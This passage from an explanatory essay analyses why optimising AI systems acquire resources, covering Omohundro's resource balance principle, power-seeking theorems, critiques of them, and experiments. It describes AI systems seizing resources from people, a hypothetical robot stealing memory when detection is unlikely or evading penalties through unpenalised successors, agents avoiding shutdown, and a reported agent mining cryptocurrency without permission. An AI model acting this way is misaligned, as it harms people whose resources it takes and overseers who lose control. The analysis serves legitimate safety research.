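*T*₁′(*s*₁) = *T*₂′(*s*₂), where *s*₂ = *S* − *s*₁.

Space is best split between the two programs when a little more of it would speed up either one by the same amount. If it would speed up the first program more, the system could save time by moving some space from the second to the first. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal.

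The same reasoning works for any number of parts. Suppose a system divides *R* units between *n* parts, and its expected utility is *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Lagrange's method combines this with the limit on the total, using a multiplier λ:

*L* = *U*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) + λ(*R* − *x*₁ − … − *x*ₙ).

If every part gets something, then at the best allocation the derivative of *L* with respect to each *x*ᵢ is zero, so

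∂*U*/∂*x*₁ = ∂*U*/∂*x*₂ = … = ∂*U*/∂*x*ₙ = λ.

Under the resource balance principle, a small extra amount of the resource would add the same utility wherever it was used, so the multiplier λ is the resource's marginal value to the whole system. The economist Hermann Heinrich Gossen published a version for personal spending in 1854, in which the last coin spent on each good brings the same satisfaction.

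For a worked example, say the chess robot has 100 gigabytes to divide between a library of openings and a library of endgames. (The numbers in this example and the ones that follow are invented for illustration.) With *x* gigabytes of openings and *y* of endgames, it expects to win

4√*x* + 3√*y*

extra games. The marginal value of space is 2/√*x* for openings and 3/(2√*y*) for endgames. Setting these equal gives √*x*/√*y* = 4/3, so *x*/*y* = 16/9. Since the total is 100, the robot should give 64 gigabytes to openings and 36 to endgames. It then expects 4 × 8 + 3 × 6 = 50 extra wins.

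Both marginal values are now 0.25, so one more gigabyte should add about a quarter of a win. The exact gain is 0.249, because the marginal value falls slightly as the robot adds the gigabyte. An even split would give 49.5 expected extra wins, and openings alone would give 40.

Both libraries get some space in this example because the first bit of space in either is extremely valuable. In other cases, the best allocation gives some uses nothing. Boyd, in *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture09*, a Stanford engineering lecture, considers a transmitter that divides its power between several channels to send as much data as possible. If channel *i* gets power *x*ᵢ, its data rate is proportional to log(αᵢ + *x*ᵢ), where αᵢ is larger for channels that benefit less from extra power. The method is called water-filling because the power is distributed like water poured into a container with an uneven floor.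 Water covers the low parts first and may never reach the high ones, and in the same way the channels with the largest αᵢ may get no power.

Suppose one unit of power is divided among three channels with α equal to 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The best allocation is 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The first two channels both reach a level of 0.85, where the marginal value is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. The third channel's marginal value is only 1/1.5, or about 0.67, even with no power. At the best allocation, marginal values have to be equal only across the parts of a system that receive something, and a part that receives nothing can have a lower marginal value. Omohundro states the principle as if marginal values were equal across every part.

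Equal marginal values don't guarantee a good allocation either. Omohundro assumes that each extra unit usually helps less than the last. Suppose instead that a library becomes more useful per gigabyte as it fills up, and the robot expects (*x*² + *y*²)/100 extra wins from libraries of *x* and *y* gigabytes. With 50 gigabytes for each library, both marginal values are 1, but the robot expects only 50 extra wins. It could expect 100 by giving all the space to either library. The even split is the worst way to use all 100 gigabytes. As Boyd explains, a point can satisfy the optimality conditions without being optimal when a problem lacks the right curvature.

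### When the supply runs out

In the first memory example, the robot should always give openings 16/25 of whatever it has. Substituting this into the formula gives

*V*(*R*) = 4 × (4/5)√*R* + 3 × (3/5)√*R* = 5√*R*.

The marginal value, 5/(2√*R*), shrinks as the supply grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.25 at 100 gigabytes and 0.025 at 10,000. If nothing penalises memory use, the robot will use all 100 gigabytes, or all of any larger supply.

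Now suppose each gigabyte in use costs the robot half a win, perhaps because it takes electricity that could have powered another game. If the robot uses *r* gigabytes, it expects

5√*r* − 0.5*r*

extra wins. This is highest when 5/(2√*r*) = 0.5, which gives *r* = 25. The robot uses 25 gigabytes, leaves 75 idle and comes out 12.5 wins ahead. If it used all 100, the cost would be 50 wins and cancel the whole benefit. Another thousand gigabytes would make no difference, so memory is no longer scarce for this robot.

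The cost doesn't have to be zero for the robot to use everything. At 0.2 wins per gigabyte, it would ideally use about 156, so with only 100 available it uses them all. Where each extra unit helps less than the last, an optimiser uses up its whole supply under two conditions:

- **No satiation:** at every level of use up to the full supply, using more would still bring some benefit.
- **Value above cost:** the marginal value of the last available unit is higher than the cost of using it.

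The first condition, local non-satiation, comes from the economic theory of consumers. A consumer's preferences are locally non-satiated if, for any collection of goods, there is another one arbitrarily close to it that the consumer prefers. Levin and Milgrom (2004) prove in *Consumer Theory* that a consumer with such preferences always spends their entire budget. If the consumer's best choice left some money over, they could afford every collection close enough to it. At least one of these would be better, so the original choice couldn't have been the best.

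This theorem assumes that leftover money is worthless. A real consumer might save the money, and an optimiser might keep some fuel for next year. Saving fits the model if you count next year's fuel as a separate good. The optimiser then divides its fuel so that the last unit used each year is equally valuable, after allowing for any risk of losing the fuel it saves. It has no general reason to use everything now, though it may plan to do so eventually.

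Holding a reserve can also mean that some units never get used. Suppose the robot could drain a battery today to win three more games, or keep it in case of a power cut. There is a 10% chance of a power cut, and without the battery the robot would then lose 50 games. The reserve is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5 wins on average, so the robot should keep it, even though there is a 90% chance that the battery will still be full at the end.

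When a system needs several resources, it can run out of one while it has plenty of another. If the robot has ten processors but only enough electricity for four, it will leave six idle. An eleventh processor would be worthless to it, but more electricity could be very valuable. Each resource has its own multiplier, and Boyd shows that at the optimum the multiplier is zero for any limit the system doesn't reach. The 75 idle gigabytes in the memory example could have the same explanation. If the loss of half a win comes from using electricity that the robot needs elsewhere, the robot leaves memory idle because it is making full use of its electricity.

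Some of a resource can also go unused when it is useful only in fixed amounts. If every useful program needs four gigabytes and the robot has ten, it can run two programs and has no use for the other two gigabytes. A slightly larger supply wouldn't help, so local non-satiation fails, even though twelve gigabytes would be better than ten.

### What self-improvement does to consumption

It is tempting to think that a more efficient system will use less. Suppose a system runs *x* processors, and each does θ units of useful work, so the total work is θ*x*. Running a processor costs *c*, and the system's utility is

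(θ*x*)^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − *cx*.

The number σ is positive and controls how quickly additional work loses value. Each time the total work doubles, the value of the next bit of work is divided by 2^σ. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives θ^(1−σ) × *x*^(−σ) = *c*, so the best number of processors is

*x* = (θ^(1−σ)/*c*)^(1/σ).

If the system rewrites its code and doubles θ, this number is multiplied by 2^((1−σ)/σ). The table compares three systems that each start with 100 processors in use and θ = 1. (The formula for utility doesn't work at σ = 1, where the usual replacement for its first term is the logarithm of θ*x*.)

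| σ | Processors in use after θ doubles | Work done before | Work done after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 71 | 100 | 141 |

Doubling efficiency therefore doubles consumption when σ is 0.5 but cuts it by about 29% when σ is 2. Each processor does twice as much work, but each extra unit of work is worth less because the system already gets more done. When σ is 0.5, the value of further work falls to 71% of what it was, so a processor becomes 2 × 0.71 = 1.41 times as valuable and the system adds processors. When σ is 2, the value of further work falls to a quarter of what it was, so a processor is worth half as much as before and the system switches some off.

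With a fixed supply, the system uses *x* or everything it has, whichever is smaller. Suppose the system with σ = 2 has 80 processors. Before the rewrite, it would ideally have 100, so it uses all 80. Afterwards, it needs only 71 and leaves nine idle. If it had 50, it would use all 50 both before and after the rewrite.

If processors are free to run, efficiency doesn't change the total at all, because the system uses every processor it has whatever σ is. This is true even when σ is 2, although utility then has a ceiling of zero that no amount of work can exceed. The system gets closer to the ceiling with every extra processor but never reaches it, so it never has a reason to stop. (A goal that can be fully satisfied is different.)

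Efficiency can still change how the system divides a free resource. Suppose the chess robot finds a way to compress its openings so that each gigabyte holds twice as much. Its expected number of extra wins becomes 4√(2*x*) + 3√*y*, and the best split moves from 64 gigabytes for openings and 36 for endgames to about 78 and 22. Expected extra wins rise from 50 to 64, but the robot still uses all 100 gigabytes. Openings get more space because, in this example, the value of an extra opening falls slowly as more are stored. If it fell quickly enough, compression would free up space for endgames instead.

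Self-improvement might also let a system do the same work with less of a resource. In his Stanford talk, Omohundro gives the example of heat from computation. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information generates *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A computer could avoid most of this heat by running a calculation forwards, copying the answer and then running the calculation backwards, so that it erases very little.

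In the model, a lower running cost always increases consumption, unless the system was already using everything it had. Halving *c* multiplies the best number of processors by 2^(1/σ), which is 4 when σ is 0.5 and 1.41 when σ is 2. If a redesign both doubled efficiency and halved the running cost, the best number would return to 100 for the system with σ = 2 and rise to 800 for the system with σ = 0.5. Omohundro's argument gives a self-improving system a reason to become more efficient, but whether the system then uses more or less depends on σ, the running cost and the size of the supply.

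### How much of this supports Omohundro's claim

In 2013 Omohundro wrote that autonomous systems will aim to make "every joule of energy, every atom" count towards expected utility. This could mean only that the system has considered the best use for each unit, which may be to keep a full battery for emergencies. On that reading, the claim is close to the definition of an optimiser. The claim that the system puts every unit to active use is much stronger and holds only under the conditions above. The difference matters for safety because a system that leaves most of its supply idle may pose much less of a threat to people who need the same resources.

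Omohundro's best illustration, from his Singularity Summit talk, is memory. He treats a memory as useful only for improving future decisions. A system that has met a tiger might keep a full record of what it learned, because the record could save its life. It could compress less important experiences or merge several into a general model, and forget those that will never be useful.

For example, suppose a full record of the tiger takes four megabytes, and the system has a one in a thousand chance of needing it. If the record would then be worth 10,000 units of utility, its expected value is 10. Suppose a one-megabyte summary has an expected value of 9. The other three megabytes then add only 1, or about 0.33 each. If the system could use that space for a summary of something else with an expected value of 2 per megabyte, it should compress the tiger record, because the choice depends on what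 the extra megabytes add and not on how important the whole memory is.

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the human body. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, a designer could improve the body by taking some space from the lungs. The two organs can still be very different sizes, since only their marginal contributions have to match. He gives no measurements for hearts and lungs, so the example explains the idea but isn't evidence that bodies follow it. He extends the principle to companies, cities, languages and the choice of which mathematical theorems to remember. He mentions studies showing that phrases for common concepts get shorter over time and that words for rare concepts fall out of use. This fits the principle, but it would also happen if people shortened whatever they said most often.

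He also says that well-known principles in economics and ecology are special cases. This holds for a company that moves money between its divisions until the last dollar earns the same return in each. It is less clear for animals that compete for food or businesses that compete for customers, because competition tends to equalise what each competitor gets, which isn't the same as what one more competitor would add to the total.

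Suppose ten birds choose between two feeding grounds. On the first, each bird finds 12 − *n* grams of food an hour when *n* birds are there. On the second, each bird always finds four grams. Birds will keep moving to the first ground until there are eight of them, where each also finds four grams. The flock then finds 40 grams an hour in total. An optimiser maximising the flock's total would take the derivative of the first ground's yield, *n*(12 − *n*), which is 12 − 2*n*, and set it equal to the four grams a bird finds on the second. It would therefore send only four birds to the first ground. Those four would find eight grams each and the other six would find four each, for a total of 56 grams. Equal payoffs across niches are therefore weak evidence that nature balances resources as an optimiser would.

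The derivation also assumes that the system knows all its marginal values, but working them out takes time and computing power. Omohundro acknowledges this in the Stanford talk, where he says that a system's decisions about its own program are economic decisions too, so it has to divide its resources between acting and thinking about how to act. He argues that this doesn't lead to an endless regress of thinking about thinking, because at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking further.

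A bounded system will therefore usually stop short of perfect balance, for the same reason that it leaves small flaws unfixed. In the memory example, a split of 65 and 35 gigabytes is only 0.003 wins worse than 64 and 36, so the robot has little reason to be precise. In the 2007 abstract, Omohundro writes that self-improvement causes systems to allocate resources "according to a universal principle". That principle is a better guide to which large imbalances real systems will correct than to the exact allocation they will reach.

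Finally, the derivation assumes a fixed supply. The multiplier of 0.25 in the memory example is roughly the most that the robot would give up for another gigabyte, whether it buys the gigabyte, builds it or takes it from someone else. A positive multiplier gives the robot a reason to get more memory, but its choice among these methods depends on how much it would have to give up for each.

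## When an optimiser takes resources from its surroundings

At the end of the last section, the chess robot had 100 gigabytes of memory and valued one more at about a quarter of a win. Suppose it can now acquire more memory, but getting each gigabyte takes up playing time worth a tenth of a win. The robot still expects 5√*R* extra wins from *R* gigabytes, so the marginal value of a gigabyte falls to 0.1 wins at *R* = 625. An optimiser would therefore acquire 525 more gigabytes and stop. The extra memory adds 75 wins and the lost playing time takes away 52.5, so the robot ends up 22.5 wins ahead.

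In general, an optimiser acquires more of a resource as long as the next unit adds more expected utility than acquiring it loses. The loss includes the effects of delay, risk and others' responses. For example, if the memory arrives after a fifth of the games are over, the same 525 gigabytes add only 60 wins, and the purchase is barely worthwhile.

Suppose the robot could take the 525 gigabytes from a neighbour's computer. The memory would be free, but if the neighbour noticed, they would have the robot switched off before it played, and it would win nothing. The robot would finish with 672.5 wins if it bought the memory and 725 if it stole the memory undetected, including the 600 it expects without any extra memory. Whether it steals therefore depends only on the chance of being caught, and theft is the better choice if that chance is below about 7%.

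### Regions an agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and its action determines the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. Resources can be energy, matter, tools or techniques.

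The agent's utility is a sum over the regions,

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state it ends up in. Anything the agent does there is purely instrumental.

The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, which is a series of actions in one region that gives back everything the agent puts in and yields something new as well. They give solar panels as an example, since panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. (Strictly, their definition requires every single step to give back what went in, so panels qualify only if building them and collecting the energy count as one step.)

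Suppose there is an orchard next to the hall where the robot plays, and the robot is indifferent to the orchard. It has fuel for 20 games and a saw it isn't using. With the saw, it could cut enough wood to power ten more games, which would bring six wins at its usual rate of 60%. The saw survives the work, so this is a cheap lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results that apply here:

- **The agent may take resources.** If a cheap lunch needs only resources that an optimal plan leaves idle, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region. When the robot has just 20 games left, the wood is useless to it, so felling trees and leaving them alone are equally good.
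- **The agent will take resources.** If resources from the region allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could otherwise reach, every optimal plan takes some. With 30 games left, the robot always cuts wood.
- **A little concern doesn't prevent this.** The agent still takes resources if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it. If the state of the orchard could never matter by more than four wins, the robot would still cut wood for the sake of six.

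If the orchard could make a difference worth ten wins, the last result would no longer apply, and the robot's choice would depend on how much damage the cutting did.

These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something, so a robot that needs a little wood might fell just one tree. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world to show how an agent could strip a whole region. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

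Suppose the agent's own region is 000, with a weight of one, and the region where people live is 101, with a weight of zero. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn one of its own bits to change another and finishes with a single 1. If it burns all three of the people's bits, it can turn its own region into 111. More generally, if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as there are bits in the region the agent is indifferent to, every optimal plan burns all, or all but one, of that region's bits.

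Giving the people's region a weight of one doesn't protect it either. The agent's best total is now four 1s, and to reach it the agent must either burn the 0 in the middle of 101 or change it to a 1. If the people wanted their region to stay as it was, they lose either way, because the agent values the region only for its 1s.

The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The agent finds the best of all possible plans, so it must know what every action will lead to.
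- Its utility is a separate amount for each region, and only final states count.
- Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources.
- Spare resources never get in the way, and the agent can always do nothing in a region.
- There are finitely many regions, states, actions and resources.
- The agent stands outside the world it acts on, and can predict how any other agents in that world will respond.

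The assumption about final states rules out a goal such as "never take anything without permission", which concerns how the agent behaves rather than how the world ends up. The assumption of perfect planning is even less realistic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can't predict when a system with limited computation would start to strip a region of its resources. They claim only that a capable enough approximate optimiser would probably do so if it could work out how.

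Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two earlier objections. One is Tipler's argument that resources are so abundant that powerful AI would leave people alone. They reply that an agent has no reason to leave resources behind just because there are plenty elsewhere. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold about 10^8 joules more. An indifferent agent would ignore this energy only if collecting it used more resources than it gained.

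This is correct for an agent with no concern for people, but a small amount of concern has more effect when resources are abundant. With a million gigabytes, another gigabyte would be worth only 0.0025 wins to the robot, a hundredth of what it would be worth at 100 gigabytes. A slight preference for leaving the neighbour's computer alone could then outweigh that gain.

Hall and Waser had argued that a powerful AI would behave ethically because trade and cooperation benefit it. In the model, this holds only while trade and cooperation bring in more resources than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to count on that condition as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

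### What the goal leaves out

Designers can make an agent indifferent to something just by leaving it out of the agent's objective. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a warning from Amodei and colleagues that an objective about one aspect of the environment may "implicitly express indifference over other aspects". An agent with such an objective might cause major disruption to gain a tiny advantage at its task.

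The resource balance principle explains why. If the goal omits some feature of the world, a resource that supports this feature has no marginal value there, so the optimiser moves it to a use where it does. Say the robot's owner has 100 units of electricity and cares about both chess and a warm house. With *x* units for chess and *y* for heating, the owner's utility is 4√*x* + 3√*y*, the same formula as in the memory example. The best split is again 64 units for chess and 36 for heating, which gives the owner a utility of 50. The robot's goal includes only chess, so it uses all 100 units for chess, and the owner's utility is 40.

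The loss is fairly mild, because good chess partly makes up for a cold house. If the owner's utility were √(*xy*) instead, nothing could make up for the lack of heating. An even split would give the owner 50, and the robot's choice would give 0. The harm from leaving something out of the goal therefore depends on whether what the goal includes can make up for it.

For the problem to arise, the omitted feature must also compete for something the robot can use. If the robot's processors worked only in a warm room, it would keep the heating on, though at a temperature that suited the processors. Self-improvement can make the problem worse, because a robot that doesn't know how to divert the heating supply may learn to.

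### Counting goals

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what an agent does with a given goal. Turner and several colleagues asked in 2021 how many of the possible goals favour seeking power, and Turner includes this work in his dissertation. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts future rewards by a factor γ. A state gives the agent power if it is a good starting point for many different goals:

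Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, *V**(*s*) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from that state, and E is an average over possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the factor at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room, from which it can move to a second room. It can stay in either room forever. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to being off and being in each room. A sufficiently patient agent will switch itself off only in the two cases where being off has a reward of 3. With 99 connected rooms and 100 different rewards, being off would be best in 1% of cases.

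The theorems generalise this example. Suppose the states that one action leads to can be relabelled so that its options are all included among those of another action. Then at least as many ways of reassigning rewards to states favour the action with more options as favour the other, however likely you think each reward function is. The result about which action is optimal also requires that the agent has no other way to reach either set of states. An agent that is switched off stays in one state for ever, so most reward functions favour staying on.

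Turner and his colleagues conjectured that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems don't establish that such agents take resources from people. Turner also predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world, which the theorems don't establish either.

The theorems also don't describe how a trained system will behave. They concern optimal policies, which real training rarely finds, and they count reward functions without identifying which ones training produces. Turner later extended them to a wide range of other decision procedures, so long as changing a procedure's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes. He argues that useful training processes often have this property. The extended results don't require perfect optimisation, but they still count possible parameter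 settings, and developers don't choose parameters at random.

### Some power or a catastrophic amount

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would pursue them.
3. These agents would pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

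He thinks the case for an existential threat needs the third claim, and that the usual arguments don't establish it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He concedes that nearly everyone pursues some power, but very few people want to rule the world, and not only because they expect to fail.

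The robot that stops at 625 gigabytes also acquires a limited amount, but it stops because it would give up more wins to acquire further gigabytes than it would gain from them. If it found a source that required it to give up only a hundredth of a win per gigabyte instead of a tenth, it would acquire 62,500 gigabytes, a hundred times as many, without any change to its goal. Thorstad's restraint comes from his values. The dispute is therefore largely about whether AI systems would have values that restrain them in the same way.

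Thorstad is fairly optimistic about this. He accepts that training can produce the wrong goal, as it did for an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then collected keys while ignoring the chests. But he thinks such failures involve very simple systems, and that broad training makes them less likely. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

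Turner had already answered the general point by noting that an AI may know what people want and still not do it if it optimises something else. GPT-4o's answer is evidence that the model understood the problem, and perhaps that its training had given it good inclinations. It is weaker evidence about a system that pursues a goal over months and can change itself.

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems themselves. One is that they are mostly about avoiding shutdown. In the usual argument, an AI that already wants to disempower people avoids shutdown so that they can't stop it, but this doesn't explain why it would want to disempower them. Another is that power in Turner's sense is just a good position for achieving one's goals, which an agent could want in order to save the whales, for example.

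Another objection is to how the theorems count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make AI harmless, or an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and wouldn't treat them as extra options. In the second case, it is hard to see why we should learn much about shutdown from counting states either.

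Developers seem to reward agents for what they achieve in the world, which would make differences between real outcomes matter more to the agents than differences between dreams. This is an assumption about training and does not follow from the theorems.

Thorstad's last objection is that a possible goal may not be a likely one. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would greatly increase the number of swaps that favour a crime, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to be a criminal. This is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to base a forecast on the theorems.

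The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may be biased towards choices that keep options open, but not towards making those options as likely as possible to remain. Disempowering humanity could even close off options, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow thinks nobody can show that AI will seek power in a worrying sense without assuming more about what it is like and what it wants.

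### Power when nobody knows the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to rescue what is true in the idea. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite series of choices. Its utility function is random, in the sense that:

- no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility
- every possible utility function has some chance of coming up, or at least others very close to it do
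- the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

An agent's power in a given position depends on its available lotteries, meaning the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about. Tarsney compares positions in four ways and proves how a random agent would choose between them:

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other position, and more | More likely to choose it than the other |
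| All the lotteries of the other position, with room to spare in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
| All the lotteries of the other position and more, after relabelling the outcomes | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| All the lotteries of the other position with room to spare, after relabelling the outcomes | More likely to choose it than the other, but not certain |

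Money, energy and computing power roughly fit the second row if they make an agent better at pursuing whatever goal it has. Tarsney warns that this takes "quite a bit of idealization".

Gallow had objected that a similar definition makes the claim that power is valuable true almost by definition, and so uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary but thinks they still matter, because they imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. In the second row, almost any agent would accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

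His fifth result is that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each.

An agent that is content with everything except one disaster should choose to rule out an outcome, since this gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 4/5. An agent that wants only one thing should choose the position where it can favour an outcome, which gives it 3/5 instead of 1/2. You would have to know something about the agent's goal to predict its choice, and most real choices involve trade-offs like this one.

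The results are more informative about agents that have a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent's goal, no position has a higher expected utility than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects most agents with such a chance to be tempted by it unless their alternative is very good or the attempt would lose them too much utility. In a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power, he thinks the value of power may be of little use in predicting what AI will do.

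This only partly answers Thorstad, because it gives a reason to worry about extreme power only for agents that could realistically get it. It also doesn't directly address harm to others. In Tarsney's example, several friends ordering a pizza would each accept any toppings another suggested, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have to disempower others. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

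### Selection without a plan

The systems discussed so far take resources because they have worked out that it helps. Systems could also come to use more resources through selection, if those that put more into copying themselves become more common. The economists Ely and Szentes (2024) study this in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, using a model of a market economy with a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine consists of hardware and software, and the software contains a number *h*. The machine turns its first *h* units of output into new machines with the same software, and the rest into goods for people.

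The efficient machine has *h* = 1, so it replaces itself once and makes consumer goods with whatever is left. If a copying error produces a few machines with *h* = 1.01, and they get as much electricity as the others, their number grows by 1% each generation, or a thousandfold in about 700 generations. This growth doesn't require foresight, whereas Gans's paperclip maker held back because it could foresee trouble with its offspring.

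Whether the market stops them depends on what buyers can see:

- **If buyers can read the software perfectly**, machines that copy themselves too much can become worthless. Firms then give them less electricity, and the efficient machines can remain dominant.
- **If buyers can't tell machines apart**, the efficient economy is unstable. The only stable outcome is one where machines make nothing but machines, and people get no consumer goods.
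- **If buyers see a slightly inaccurate measure of how many copies a machine made**, the only stable outcome is the same, however small the inaccuracy.

The last result is surprising, since you might expect a nearly perfect measure to work nearly perfectly. Suppose the error in the measure is never more than *a*. An efficient machine can then produce a reading as high as 1 + *a*, so buyers can be sure that a machine makes too many copies only if its reading is above that. Even if they destroyed all its offspring whenever this happened, its line would still multiply each generation by at least

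*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*),

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no more than *x*.

For example, if *a* is 0.1 and errors become steadily rarer towards that limit, a machine with *h* = 1.05 is detected 12.5% of the time. If buyers destroyed its offspring in those cases, its line would shrink, since 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92. But a machine with *h* = 1.01 is detected only 0.5% of the time, so its line would grow, since 1.01 × 0.995 is about 1.005. A more accurate measure would let buyers detect smaller deviations, but sufficiently small ones would still spread.

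The proof needs the largest errors to be very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with *h* = 1.01 would be detected 5% of the time, the lower bound on its growth would be below 1, and the argument for instability would fail. Buyers in the model also see only one reading, from the machine that produced the one they are buying. If they kept records, they could easily detect a 1% excess by averaging the readings from 400 ancestors. By then the line would have grown only about sevenfold at the lower bound.

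Ely and Szentes show convincingly that systems can shift resources towards their own reproduction without any of them being an optimiser, and that ordinary market prices may not prevent this. They don't work out how long consumption would take to disappear, and their model has no government to step in when it falls.

### Resource-taking in real systems

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of ROME, an Alibaba-linked AI agent, reports that the agent diverted computing capacity to mining cryptocurrency without permission during training. The paper's account of the incident doesn't describe the agent as changing its own code or goal.

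In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) deliberately set up selection for gaining storage space, a resource that an AI system could in principle use to keep copies of itself. They gave a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, access to a simulated network of computers and had it explore the network, propose ways to free up space, and write and run the code. They trained each new version only on the records of attempts that gained space. This produced three lines of models, with 13 versions each.

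The lines differed in their training records. The researchers trained one on all the records collected so far. In repeated tests, its first version freed about 3% of the available space and its last about 17%, although more than half of this gain came in the first round of training. For a second line, they used only the three most recent sets of records after the early versions, and the space freed rose from about 3% to 9%.

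The third used records from three high-scoring earlier versions, but this didn't keep it improving. During training runs, its score rose from 4.5% to 13.9% by version 11, then fell back to 4.5% by version 13. Dodgson and colleagues suggest that it kept tricks that worked well in particular situations but lost the basic skills needed to combine them.

The models also became much less likely to write working code at the first attempt. In two of the lines, the first-attempt success rate fell to zero during training runs, even though more of their code worked in the end. Dodgson and colleagues interpret this as a learned strategy of failing on purpose to get useful information from error messages. A simpler explanation is that later versions may just have learned to imitate the failures, because when an attempt gained space, the researchers gave equal credit to every step that led to it, including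 code that had failed and needed fixing.

The results show that repeated training on successful attempts can make a model better at acquiring a resource it has been told to acquire. The line trained on all the records kept most of this skill on Windows computers, where its last version freed 15.7% of the space, compared with 3.6% for the original model. The experiment doesn't show that selection creates a tendency to seek resources, because the researchers instructed the model from the start to find and free up space. No model's survival depended on its success, either. The researchers selected among records of behaviour rather than competing systems, and they kept the third line going after it had collapsed.

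## Limiting how much a self-modifying system consumes

The chess robot in the last section would steal memory whenever its chance of being caught was below about 7%. To prevent this, designers can put a resource limit in the robot's goal, its decision rule or the machinery it runs on. Because the robot can rewrite itself, the test for any such limit is whether the robot would gain, by its current decision rule, from removing the limit or building a successor without it.

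### Penalties for particular acts

Omohundro imagines stopping the robot from robbing people at cash machines by giving it very low utility whenever it is within ten feet of one. He compares the effect to a feeling of revulsion. If a robbery would bring in money worth 5 wins and the penalty is 20, going near the machine leaves the robot 15 wins worse off. Deleting the penalty first doesn't help, because the robot evaluates the deletion with its present utility function, which still includes the penalty.

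If the penalty covers only the robot's own position, the robot can gain by building a second machine without the penalty and sending it to do the robbing. The designers can remove this gain by making the penalty cover everything the robot builds.

Even with a penalty that covers successors, the robot still has a use for money. Omohundro expects it to stand just over ten feet from the machine and rob people there. If the designers penalize stealing money, it may steal something else, or find a way to get money that doesn't count as stealing. If they penalize taking things by force, it may hire people to do it. Each penalty rules out one plan, but the robot can pick the best of those that remain, and a robot that improves itself will think of more plans than its designers did.

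A penalty also deters the robot only when it is larger than the gain. If the robot found a bank vault worth 30 wins, it would accept the penalty of 20 and go in.

### Goals that can be fully satisfied

Designers could give a system a goal that it can finish, instead of penalising particular acts. Suppose the goal is to make exactly 100 items, with a utility of 1 if there are exactly 100 and 0 otherwise. This looks safe, since a 101st item is useless. The system makes what it believes are 100 items, but there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted. Suppose each recount, with any correction it leads to, reduces the remaining chance of error by 90%.

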